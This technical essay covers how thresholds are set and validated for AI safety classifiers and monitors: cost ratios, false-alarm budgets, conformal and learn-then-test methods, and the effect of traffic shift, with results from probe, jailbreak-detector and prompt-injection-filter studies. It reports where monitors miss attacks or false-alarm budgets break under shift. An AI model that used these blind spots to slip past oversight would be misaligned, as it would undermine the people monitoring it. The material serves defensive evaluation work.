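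A classifier with a high AUROC can be worse than no classifier if its threshold is badly chosen. If the developer lowered the threshold on the first classifier's balanced score from 0.5 to 0.2, the total would be about 112,000, which is more than the total with no classifier.

Calibration alone doesn't help either. Suppose an engineer corrects the first classifier's scores for the real base rate but keeps the threshold at 0.5. The cost rises from 55,000 to about 87,600, because the system now blocks only exchanges that are more likely harmful than not. On the corrected scale the threshold should be 0.1%, so the probabilities have to be accurate near that value. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited models that return a probability for each option a program gives them. They report that rescaling with a single temperature failed in the tail of the scores, where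 an extreme cost ratio had put the threshold.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, describes 0.5 as the usual threshold and shows how much can depend on that choice. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their highest F1 scores at thresholds around 0.1 and got worse as the threshold rose, so a comparison only at 0.5 would underrate them. Gemma 3 27B, a general model without safety fine-tuning, hardly changed with the threshold and tended to flag too much at any setting. These results aren't a recommendation to use 0.1, because F1 doesn't account for how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and the benchmark isn't live traffic.

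Developers can also make 0.5 the right threshold by changing the training data. Elkan's formula multiplies the number of harmless examples by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold the operator would use with the original data. Here that means dividing the number by 1,000, which leaves about 1,000 harmless examples for every 100 harmful ones. Elkan advises against this method, at least for the Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers of the time, because rebalancing had little effect on them. Training on the original data and calculating the threshold afterwards is simpler, and it lets an operator change the weight given to each type of error without retraining.

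### Actual and minimum detection cost

Researchers in speaker verification, who test whether two recordings are of the same person, have long measured the threshold separately from the ranking. They use a detection cost, which is the average cost per trial:

detection cost = π · C_FN · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · C_FP · FPR

The actual detection cost uses the threshold the system's developers fixed before seeing the test labels. The minimum detection cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data, which the evaluator finds using the labels. The difference between the two is the loss due to the developers' choice of threshold. It is zero if they chose the best threshold, even if the system ranks examples poorly.

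We can divide both costs by the cost of the best policy that ignores the scores, which in our example is to flag nothing. The classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 then has a minimum cost of 0.27 in all three of its rows, but its actual cost is 0.27 at the best threshold, 0.55 at the default and 0.84 at the very strict one. AUROC doesn't reflect these differences because it is 0.99 at every threshold. If the actual cost is above 1, the operator would do better without the classifier.

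Brümmer and de Villiers call the ROC curve an "optimistic" view of a system for this reason. Every point on the curve is achievable in principle, but someone still has to find its threshold, and the actual cost can never be lower than the minimum. In their test, developers submit log likelihood ratios and the evaluator applies the cost-minimising threshold to them, so the actual cost also reflects whether the scores are calibrated at that threshold.

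*Automatic Quality Assessment for Audio-Visual Verification Systems* (Antipov, Gengembre and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a contest run by the US standards agency NIST, where systems had to recognise people in videos by voice and face. The team first combined the voice and face scores by adding them, then tried logistic regression instead.

| Way of combining the scores | Equal error rate | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
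|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 0.66% | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66% | 0.032 | 0.034 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, and like AUROC it depends only on the ranking. The two systems have the same equal error rate, and the second system, the sum, has a very slightly lower minimum cost. But the threshold loss fell from 0.012 to 0.002, so the second system's decisions would have had a lower actual cost, the measure the contest used to rank systems.

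The minimum cost is slightly too low because the evaluator picks the threshold using the same labels it uses to calculate the cost. With few harmful examples, some of the gap between actual and minimum cost is therefore noise.

### The weights in the Gemini probe study

Few safety papers are as open about how they weight errors as the January 2026 study of cyberattack probes by Kramár and colleagues. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The data for setting thresholds contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected the test results but not the thresholds.

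These weights apply to error rates, and harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones, so the weights don't make a single false alarm ten times as bad as a single miss. Weighting the two rates 50 to 5 puts the best operating point where the ROC curve has a slope of 10. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this makes a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, as in our worked example. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, the same weights would make a miss only ten times as bad as a false alarm.

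The team then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, without changing the thresholds. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. Three of the designs gave these results:

| How the probe combines token scores | FPR, short | Missed, short | FPR, long | Missed, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
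| Highest single token, for each of 20 scoring rules | 1.12% | 9.5% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |

The three differ little on short prompts. On long ones, the second flags most of the harmless prompts because a maximum tends to rise with length, and the third misses nearly every attack because a short harmful request barely changes an average over a million tokens. The thresholds were reasonable for the prompts the team used to set them.

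An appendix suggests that much of the second probe's failure came from the threshold. The team had originally given missed attacks a weight of 1, which leads to stricter thresholds. With that weight, the probe's FPR on long prompts was 23.40% instead of 82.14%, and it still missed only 0.9% of long attacks. The threshold may not explain the whole change, because the team kept the best of 100 training runs each time and the new weights may have selected a different run. Even 23.40% is far too high for a filter that flagged only 0.14% of ordinary short prompts.

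The team dropped the weight of 1 because the probes missed too many attacks. The probe it selected for further experiments, the first in the table, missed 16.7% of short attacks under the old weights and 8.6% under the new ones. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Adjusting the weights after seeing results like these is a reasonable way for a team to find out how many more false alarms it will accept to catch more attacks, as long as it discloses the change, as this team did.

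The choice of weights also changed the classifiers' ranking. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted test error with the new weights but came eighth with the old ones. It returns only yes or no, so its error rates were the same under both sets of weights, while the probes' thresholds could be adjusted to suit each set.

### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Comparing monitors can also mislead if each has its own threshold. A monitor that flags half of all prompts at random catches 50% of harmful prompts. This looks better than a model that refuses 32% of them, although the random monitor cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

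This is why an October 2026 study by Mishra and colleagues matched every monitor's false-alarm rate to that of the language model's own refusals. The typical model refused 4.5% of harmless reworded prompts and 32% of harmful ones. Latent Guard caught the 23% mentioned earlier when it read activations at the end of the user's request, and 44% when it read them just before the reply.

These are medians over 15 models. The typical gain within a model was 7 percentage points, which is smaller than the two figures suggest. The monitor caught clearly more than the refusals did in 12 models and clearly fewer in none. Matching the false-alarm rates therefore shows a real difference in ranking at this rate, which a comparison at the monitor's own threshold could not have shown.

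Ranking by AUROC would have put a different classifier first. This version of Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.78, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 had 0.81 but caught only 40% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier trained on the text of the prompts also had 0.81 and caught 35%.

The gain is less useful for safety than it appears. Activations just before the reply largely reflect the model's own decision to refuse, so the monitor is a poor independent check on that decision. The team also counted refusals by searching replies for set phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of the extra 12 points therefore come from refusals that the search missed.

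Matching also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. The team trained a linear probe on 2,000 examples per class and set its threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a request for synonyms to "murder" in an essay. The probe beat the refusals by 47 percentage points. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts made to look like jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the refusals. When the threshold was set on those prompts instead, the probe caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did.

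### Can the threshold be fixed later?

One might reply that none of this counts against AUROC, because an operator can change a threshold in seconds, whereas improving the ranking takes new training data and perhaps a new model. On this view, developers should work on the ranking first and leave the threshold to whoever deploys the classifier.

This is right about the order of work. In the table above, changing only the threshold cuts the cost from 55,000 to 26,700, whereas recalibration cannot fix a bad ranking. Mishra's team found a case of bad ranking. On prompts written to look like jailbreaks, Latent Guard at its published threshold did only slightly better than chance. Some models' monitors passed most of the harmful prompts and others flagged most of the harmless ones, and moving the threshold would only have exchanged one failure for the other.

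An operator can fix a bad threshold only after noticing that it is wrong, and published results often omit the error rates that would help. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined filters that screen documents for planted text before a language model reads them. On one test set, their own filter had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its working threshold. At a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 32.1%. Moving the threshold would therefore have caught most of the missed documents, but many operators would reject that false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences, 12 of which gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

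Some classifiers also leave little to adjust, like the reasoning guard model in Na's comparison, whose scores were nearly all 0 or 1.

A new threshold may also fail to do what the operator intended. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that predict from activations whether an AI agent will take an unsafe action. Two monitors with thresholds meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10% had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. Another caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give a 5% rate, though an operator who had seen only its AUROC of 0.922 would have expected it to work. Part of the reason is that Gao's AUROC compares single attempts at a task, while the alarm rates count any alarm in a group of ten attempts, so the threshold has to be higher. The sample of unsafe cases was also small, just below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

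Until 2008, NIST's speaker verification evaluations used costs and a base rate that put the best threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 10, much as in our example. In 2010, NIST changed them so that the best threshold was about 1,000. Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems, and that the organisers had underestimated how many test trials they needed. Calibration was difficult even without a change to the ranking algorithms, because few different-speaker trials score high enough to show where such a strict threshold should go.

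### What if nobody can state the costs?

A second objection is that the rule requires a number nobody has. It is hard to say how many annoyed users are as bad as one successful request for help with a weapon, and an operator may feel that any answer would be arbitrary or even offensive.

Every threshold implies how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. For the classifier with an AUROC of 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced score is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as about 10,000 false alarms. A threshold that gives an FPR of 0.001% is best only if a miss is as bad as 1.8 false alarms. An operator who finds 1.8 absurdly low can conclude that this threshold is too strict without having to name the correct ratio.

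The ratio doesn't have to be precise either. Suppose a miss is actually as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but the operator guesses 300. The resulting threshold does as much harm as 31,500 false alarms, compared with 26,700 at the best threshold, an increase of 18%. A guess of 3,000 increases the harm by 20%, while the default threshold of 0.5 more than doubles it. Small errors near the best threshold add little harm because the extra false alarms and extra catches nearly balance.

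Costs also vary between exchanges, and a single cost ratio for everything can be worse than a rough ratio for each kind of harm. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank that refuses a payment gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. A bank that approves it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%. A safety team can likewise set a lower threshold for biological weapons than for insults, if the scores for both are calibrated.

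For the most severe harms, accurately weighing misses against false alarms may lead to a threshold that no operator could use. If a miss were as bad as a million false alarms, the best threshold for the same classifier would block 40% of harmless traffic. The rule is still correct for that classifier and that ratio, but the operator needs a better classifier or a less disruptive response than blocking, such as a second check that most users never notice.

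Many operators avoid the question by choosing the highest FPR they can tolerate and accepting the resulting TPR. This is often practical, since a company usually knows how many wrongly blocked users or manual reviews it can handle. But the limit still implies a ratio of false alarms to misses, which is worth working out before settling on the limit. For the classifier in our example, an FPR of 0.1% implies about 86 false alarms per miss.

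## How is a threshold set for a fixed false-alarm budget, and how much data does it take?

An operator can turn a false-alarm budget, the highest FPR they will accept, into a threshold using only harmless exchanges. For a budget of 1%, they run the classifier on 1,000 harmless exchanges that it didn't train on and set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten of the exchanges, or 1%, score above it.

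### How far the usual threshold can miss

The threshold's FPR is 1% on this sample but can differ on the traffic, because another 1,000 exchanges would have had a different eleventh-highest score. If no scores are tied, the true FPR has a 95% range of about 0.55% to 1.8% and exceeds the budget 58% of the time. With 10,000 exchanges, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%, but the true FPR still exceeds the budget slightly more than half the time.

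Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets and a budget of 5%. The usual rule kept the true false-alarm rate within the budget in only about half of the datasets. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

Some detectors use the highest score in the harmless sample as the threshold. A new harmless item exceeds it with probability 1/(m + 1), where m is the sample size, so the amount of data determines the FPR. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of computer intrusion detectors, reports that shrinking the sample used to set one threshold raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, with the same detector and test scores.

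A reported FPR can also be wrong because of how the software calculates it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined text-similarity filters for AI agents. The filters' public code interpolated between points on the ROC curve, and for one classifier it gave an FPR of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5. A direct count found 23 false positives among 1,500 harmless texts, or 1.5%.

### A threshold with a stated confidence

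The remedy is to set the threshold a little higher, by an amount that depends on the sample size. Tong's team calls this Neyman–Pearson classification because it limits one kind of error and then minimises the other.

Let α be the budget, and let δ be the chance the operator will accept of going over it. Suppose the threshold is the r-th highest of m harmless scores. Now imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The engineer's threshold is over budget only if it lies below the ideal one, which happens only if fewer than r of the m exchanges score above the ideal one. Each exchange does so with probability α, so

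chance of going over budget = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ r − 1)

where Bin(m, α) is the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The engineer picks the largest r for which this chance is at most δ. For 1,000 exchanges, a 1% budget and 95% confidence, r is 5, so only four exchanges in the sample score above the threshold instead of ten.

This caution lowers the detection rate. The table uses a 1% budget and 95% confidence. Its last column gives the TPR at the average FPR for the earlier classifier, whose scores follow two normal curves with an AUROC of 0.99.

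| Harmless exchanges | Flagged in the sample | Average true FPR | TPR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 76% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.70% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 82% |

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a simpler bound for the plain quantile. With probability 1 − δ, the true FPR exceeds the budget by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of exchanges. For 1,000 exchanges and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points, which is too loose for a 1% budget. The bound is looser than the binomial formula because it has to hold for every possible threshold at once, not only the one in use.

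### The minimum sample

Even the highest score in the sample may be too low to serve as the threshold. It is over budget if all m exchanges happen to score below the ideal threshold, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Bringing that down to δ requires

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Budget | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
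| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence and a small budget, the minimum sample size is roughly three divided by the budget. To certify a target like Anthropic's of refusing 0.1% of WildChat, an operator would need at least 2,995 conversations. A larger sample is better, because at the minimum size the average FPR is only about a third of the budget.

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent harmless units, so ten near-copies of one homework question count for little more than one. Harmful exchanges hidden among them tend to score high and push the threshold up, so the system flags less than the budget allows. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the rank for mislabelled examples, which lowers the threshold. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an operator can mostly ignore this problem with a 1% budget,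 but with a 0.01% budget the hidden harmful exchanges could account for every flag the budget allows.

This procedure guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on misses. A classifier that scored exchanges at random would get the same guarantee, yet it would flag about the same share of harmful exchanges as harmless ones. To limit misses instead, the engineer can apply the rule to harmful examples, with at least 59 needed to certify a miss rate below 5%. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, extends the rule to several ordered classes and limits how often a case is assigned to a less severe class than its true one.

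### Average guarantees and tied scores

*ConformalGuard* uses a weaker guarantee, from a method called conformal prediction. For each new email, it computes

p = (1 + number of harmless emails that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

and acts if p is at most α. This keeps the FPR within the budget on average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. With a 1% budget, it needs only 99 harmless examples, and with 1,000 examples it allows nine above the threshold instead of four. An average may be good enough for an operator who draws a new sample every day. An operator who sets the threshold once gets only one draw, so the stricter rule is safer.

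When asked for the probability that each email was phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values. A threshold tuned for an FPR of 1% on about 1,700 harmless emails gave an FPR of 4.0% on test emails. With that many tuning emails, sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Ties are a more likely one. If many emails have a score exactly equal to the threshold, and the system flags scores at the threshold as well as above it, it flags all of those emails.

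The conformal rule, using 2,000 other harmless emails, reduced the FPR to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's scores took ten values, and the threshold that met the budget flagged just 0.1% of harmless emails, so recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomised runs per email gave 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2%. A fine-grained score is therefore useful even if the operator never treats it as a probability.

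### False alarms per step and per task

Repeated checks add up to more false alarms, as ResponseGuard's sentence-by-sentence checks did. If the steps of a task are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of p, then over n steps

false-alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If steps are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Real steps are rarely independent. Over ten steps, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm could be as low as 5%, if a false alarm on one step always comes with false alarms on the other nine, or as high as 50%, if no task ever has more than one.

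A false-alarm budget should be set for the unit that a false alarm affects. This is the message if a reviewer reads flagged messages individually, and the task if an alarm stops an agent's work. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a probe for whether an agent was about to reveal a secret to another agent that kept asking for it. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless model calls, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But an episode could last 20 rounds, with one or more calls in each, so halting at any alarm would have stopped most harmless episodes.

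An engineer can set a false-alarm budget per task by taking the highest score in each harmless task and applying the order-statistic rule to these maxima. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for agents whose work a verifier scores step by step. The scores within a task can be correlated in any way, as long as the tasks are independent. A 1% budget then requires at least 299 harmless tasks, however many steps they contain. The sample needs the same mix of task lengths as real traffic, because longer tasks tend to have higher maxima.

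*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also counts a false alarm whenever any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold. Its single threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limits on two sets of harmful and harmless text. A classifier trained for step-by-step detection caught nearly all the harmful sequences in one set, but Llama Guard always caught less than 80% of those in the other, although the false-alarm guarantee was the same.

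### Four tests of alarm thresholds

Gao applied all these requirements in four case studies. Each threshold had to keep false alarms within a budget of 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence, on independent units that the monitor hadn't trained on. The table shows monitors that combine a model's activations with predictions from the visible text. "Negative units" are cases without the predicted event, the equivalent of harmless exchanges.

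| Setting | Predicted event | Negative units for setting the threshold | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models Under Pressure | The request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will carry out a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

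In the first setting, 69 units were barely enough for a 5% budget, so the threshold was the highest score in the sample. The monitor then flagged only 0.7% of the negative test cases. A larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and caught more positive cases.

On AgentDojo, each case was a task that an agent attempted ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did. The monitor mentioned earlier with an AUROC of 0.922 was a second activation monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request. It detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% threshold. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 9%, which would still be poor.

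At the 10% budget, the false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% reported earlier correspond to 14 and 15 of 75 safe cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only 0.17% of the time, so the distributions probably differed, and no sample size protects against that. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports that thresholds meant for an FPR of 5% gave 16% to 17% on another dataset. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) found that industrial detectors' alarm rates didn't carry over from a simulator to a real plant, although their ranking partly did.

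The choice of unit also changed the AgentDojo results. With one attempt per case, a monitor that read only the visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at a 5% false-alarm budget. With ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38, because the threshold had to be above the highest of several safe scores.

ST-WebAgentBench had 2,237 scored steps in its test set, but Gao had only 23 independent task templates for setting the threshold. That is below the minimum of 29 for a 10% budget and 59 for 5%, so no threshold qualified. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an FPR of 0%, and Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success. With 23 templates, the smallest budget Gao could have certified was 12.2%.

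Probes still helped in the first two settings, where adding activations to the text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 and 11 percentage points. Gao also retrained the LASR activation monitor to rank well at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. But Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection worse.

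### Learn-then-test

The order-statistic rule works because raising the threshold never increases the FPR. Other error rates can move either way. For example, an operator might want to limit the share of harmful inputs among those the system allows. Raising the threshold can let through more harmful inputs but also more inputs in total, so that share can rise or fall. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by running a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold.

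The engineer lists the candidates before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the engineer calculates the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed if its true error rate were over budget. The candidate passes if this p-value is low enough. Testing many candidates gives more chances of a lucky pass, so the engineer either divides the p-value cutoff, δ, by the number of candidates or tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes is within the budget, so the operator can pick whichever is most useful.

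Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, applied this to models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision. Four of their six datasets concerned safety or moderation, and two the relevance of documents. On the safety datasets, the budget limits harm among allowed inputs. If a threshold allows N calibration inputs and K of them are harmful, then

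p-value = P(Bin(N, α) ≤ K)

With δ set at 10%, a threshold passes if its p-value is at most 0.10. Suppose a threshold allows 200 inputs and the budget is 5%, so at most 5% of allowed inputs may be harmful. If five of the 200 are harmful, the p-value is 0.06 and the threshold passes. If six are harmful, the p-value is 0.12 and it fails, even though six in 200 is only 3%.

The researchers compared this with two simpler rules on 47 model-dataset pairs, at six budgets from 5% to 50%. The percentages below cover only the settings where a rule gave a threshold whose error rate could be measured on the test set.

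| Rule | Over budget on test data |
|---|---:|
| Trust the score and set the threshold equal to the budget | 42.0% |
| Pick the most useful threshold that meets the budget on calibration data | 51.7% |
| Learn-then-test | 7.8% |

The second rule fails about half the time, as the plain quantile did for Tong's team. Learn-then-test failed much less often, but it found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 with a 5% budget. When it finds none, the system has to block everything.

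Good calibration did not guarantee a usable threshold. On ATBench, a collection of recorded agent runs, a model called Jev was better calibrated than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with an ECE of 0.076 against 0.230. With a budget of 15%, learn-then-test found no acceptable threshold for Jev. For GPT-6 Luna, it found one that allowed 56% of the safe runs, and 12% of the runs it allowed were unsafe. GPT-6 Luna ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.842 against Jev's 0.768.

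Even where Jev was well calibrated, setting the threshold equal to the budget blocked more harmless prompts than necessary. On the WildGuardMix prompts, where Jev's ECE was 0.034, a threshold of 0.15 allowed 69% of harmless prompts, and 3.3% of allowed prompts were harmful. The learn-then-test threshold allowed 97% of harmless prompts, and 12.8% of allowed prompts were harmful, which was within the 15% budget. The difference arises because the budget applies to the average risk of allowed prompts, which is much lower than the 0.15 limit the threshold sets for each one.

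These budgets make sense only for datasets like the ones used here, in which between 44% and 67% of the test examples are positive. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a system that allows everything easily meets a 5% budget. A stricter target would be half the base rate, or fewer than one harmful exchange in 20,000 allowed. Certifying that would take about 60,000 labelled exchanges, all of them harmless.

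Testing too many candidate rules can leave none that pass. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used learn-then-test to silence false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care while limiting the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. They tried 885 candidate rules and divided δ by 885, so a rule that silences no genuine alarms needs 191 silenced alarms to pass at a 5% budget, instead of 59. In the stricter version of their test, which chose a rule on one part of the data and checked it on another, the full set of candidates gave an acceptable rule in 1 of 15 runs. Choosing the set of candidates on separate data first raised this to 8 of 15.

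Their results also show that a budget for errors among silenced alarms does not cap the share of all genuine alarms that the system silences. When they loosened this budget from 5% to 10%, that share rose from 2.4% to 16%.

### A budget or a cost ratio?

A false-alarm budget is easier to check than a cost-based threshold. The engineer needs only harmless exchanges, which are plentiful, and can use any score that ranks inputs. A cost-based threshold requires a cost ratio, plus either calibrated probabilities or enough harmful examples to estimate misses. Kramár and colleagues used a cost-based threshold, so their false-alarm rate resulted from the cost weights instead of being set in advance.

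A fixed budget doesn't account for how much harm extra false alarms would prevent. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the harmful share of traffic rises to one in 100, as in the earlier wave of attacks. For the classifier with an AUROC of 0.99, the best FPR rises from about 1% to about 17%, and the system then misses about 1% of attacks. A fixed 1% budget would keep the threshold unchanged, and the system would still miss 17% of attacks.

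An operator can chothe threshold by cost and then check its false-alarm rate on fresh harmless exchanges. The binomial formula still applies, with the number of flagged exchanges in place of r − 1. In ordinary traffic, the best threshold for this classifier would flag about 95 of 10,000 harmless exchanges. The operator could then certify with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1.2%, but not that it is below 1%, which would require at most 83 flagged exchanges.

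## Do calibration and thresholds survive a change of traffic?

A threshold certified on 1,000 harmless exchanges keeps its false-alarm rate only while the traffic resembles those exchanges. A change in traffic probably explains Gao's missed budgets. The problem a change causes, and how easily an operator can fix it, depend on whether the change is in the base rate, the kinds of harmless input or the kinds of harmful input.

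### Three kinds of change

The table starts with the classifier that has an AUROC of 0.99 and a threshold giving an FPR of 1%, in traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and changes one thing at a time. The new harmless inputs, which might be security questions, score one standard deviation higher on average than ordinary ones. The new attacks score 1.5 standard deviations above ordinary harmless inputs, compared with 3.3 for the old attacks.

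| Change | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.990 | 83% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Harm becomes ten times as common | 0.990 | 83% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| A tenth of harmless inputs are of a new kind | 0.986 | 83% | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| A fifth of harmful inputs are of a new kind | 0.963 | 71% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

A change in the base rate alone changes precision but not AUROC, TPR or FPR. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, calls this prior probability shift. The base-rate correction described earlier fixes the classifier's probabilities. Accuracy and F1 also change, so a monitor that tracks such measures can raise an alarm when only the base rate has changed, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out.

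New harmless inputs nearly double the FPR here, while AUROC falls by only 0.004. Adding a constant to the logits can't correct the probabilities, because the error varies with the score. The classifier's predicted odds of harm are too high by a factor of 1.5 at the threshold, and by a factor of 4.2 at a score four standard deviations above the average for ordinary harmless inputs.

New attacks lower the TPR and leave the FPR unchanged. They also make low-scoring exchanges more likely to be harmful. An exchange with the average score of harmless exchanges is now about 15 times as likely to be harmful as its calibrated probability indicates. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a new form of fraud, which changes the probability of fraud only for the transactions it involves. A check averaged over all traffic can easily miss a change like that.

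An operator can also rewrite the policy, so that the same inputs get different labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of ways to estimate base rates from unlabelled data, uses the term "concept shift" for a change in the boundary between classes. It reports that no known method is designed to cope with this kind of shift. After a policy change, the operator needs new labels.

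### Curated prompts and real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to four jailbreak detectors when harmless inputs change. The detectors all use a language model's internal signals, and were tested on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each. One is a linear probe. Another, GradSafe, compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, while HiddenDetect detects signs of refusal in the activations. The fourth, MTK, compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, then scores how unusual the result is for a harmless prompt.

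The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. The table shows the share flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
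| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most of these rates are higher. MTK had a lower FPR when the team set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the high rates came from the kind of prompt rather than the number of prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because some of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different Dolly prompts, but because they shared a source with the reference prompts, they scored lower than real users' prompts and made the threshold too low.

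Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead lowered MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered detection. On Llama-2, the earlier threshold had caught an average of 96.5% of prompts across twelve families of jailbreak, while also flagging almost a quarter of ordinary users' prompts. With the new threshold, MTK caught 57.0% of the jailbreak prompts.

Other studies found similar failures. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. Their probes then flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which is a severe test because those prompts are written to sound alarming. Calibrating the scores first doesn't prevent the problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, two sets of calibrated scores had FPRs of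 5.1% and 6.0% on the benchmark used to set their thresholds, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another.

When traffic changes, even a very strict threshold can produce false alarms and miss most of what it should catch. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, one text-similarity filter flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies and caught only one of the 19 replies it was meant to catch.

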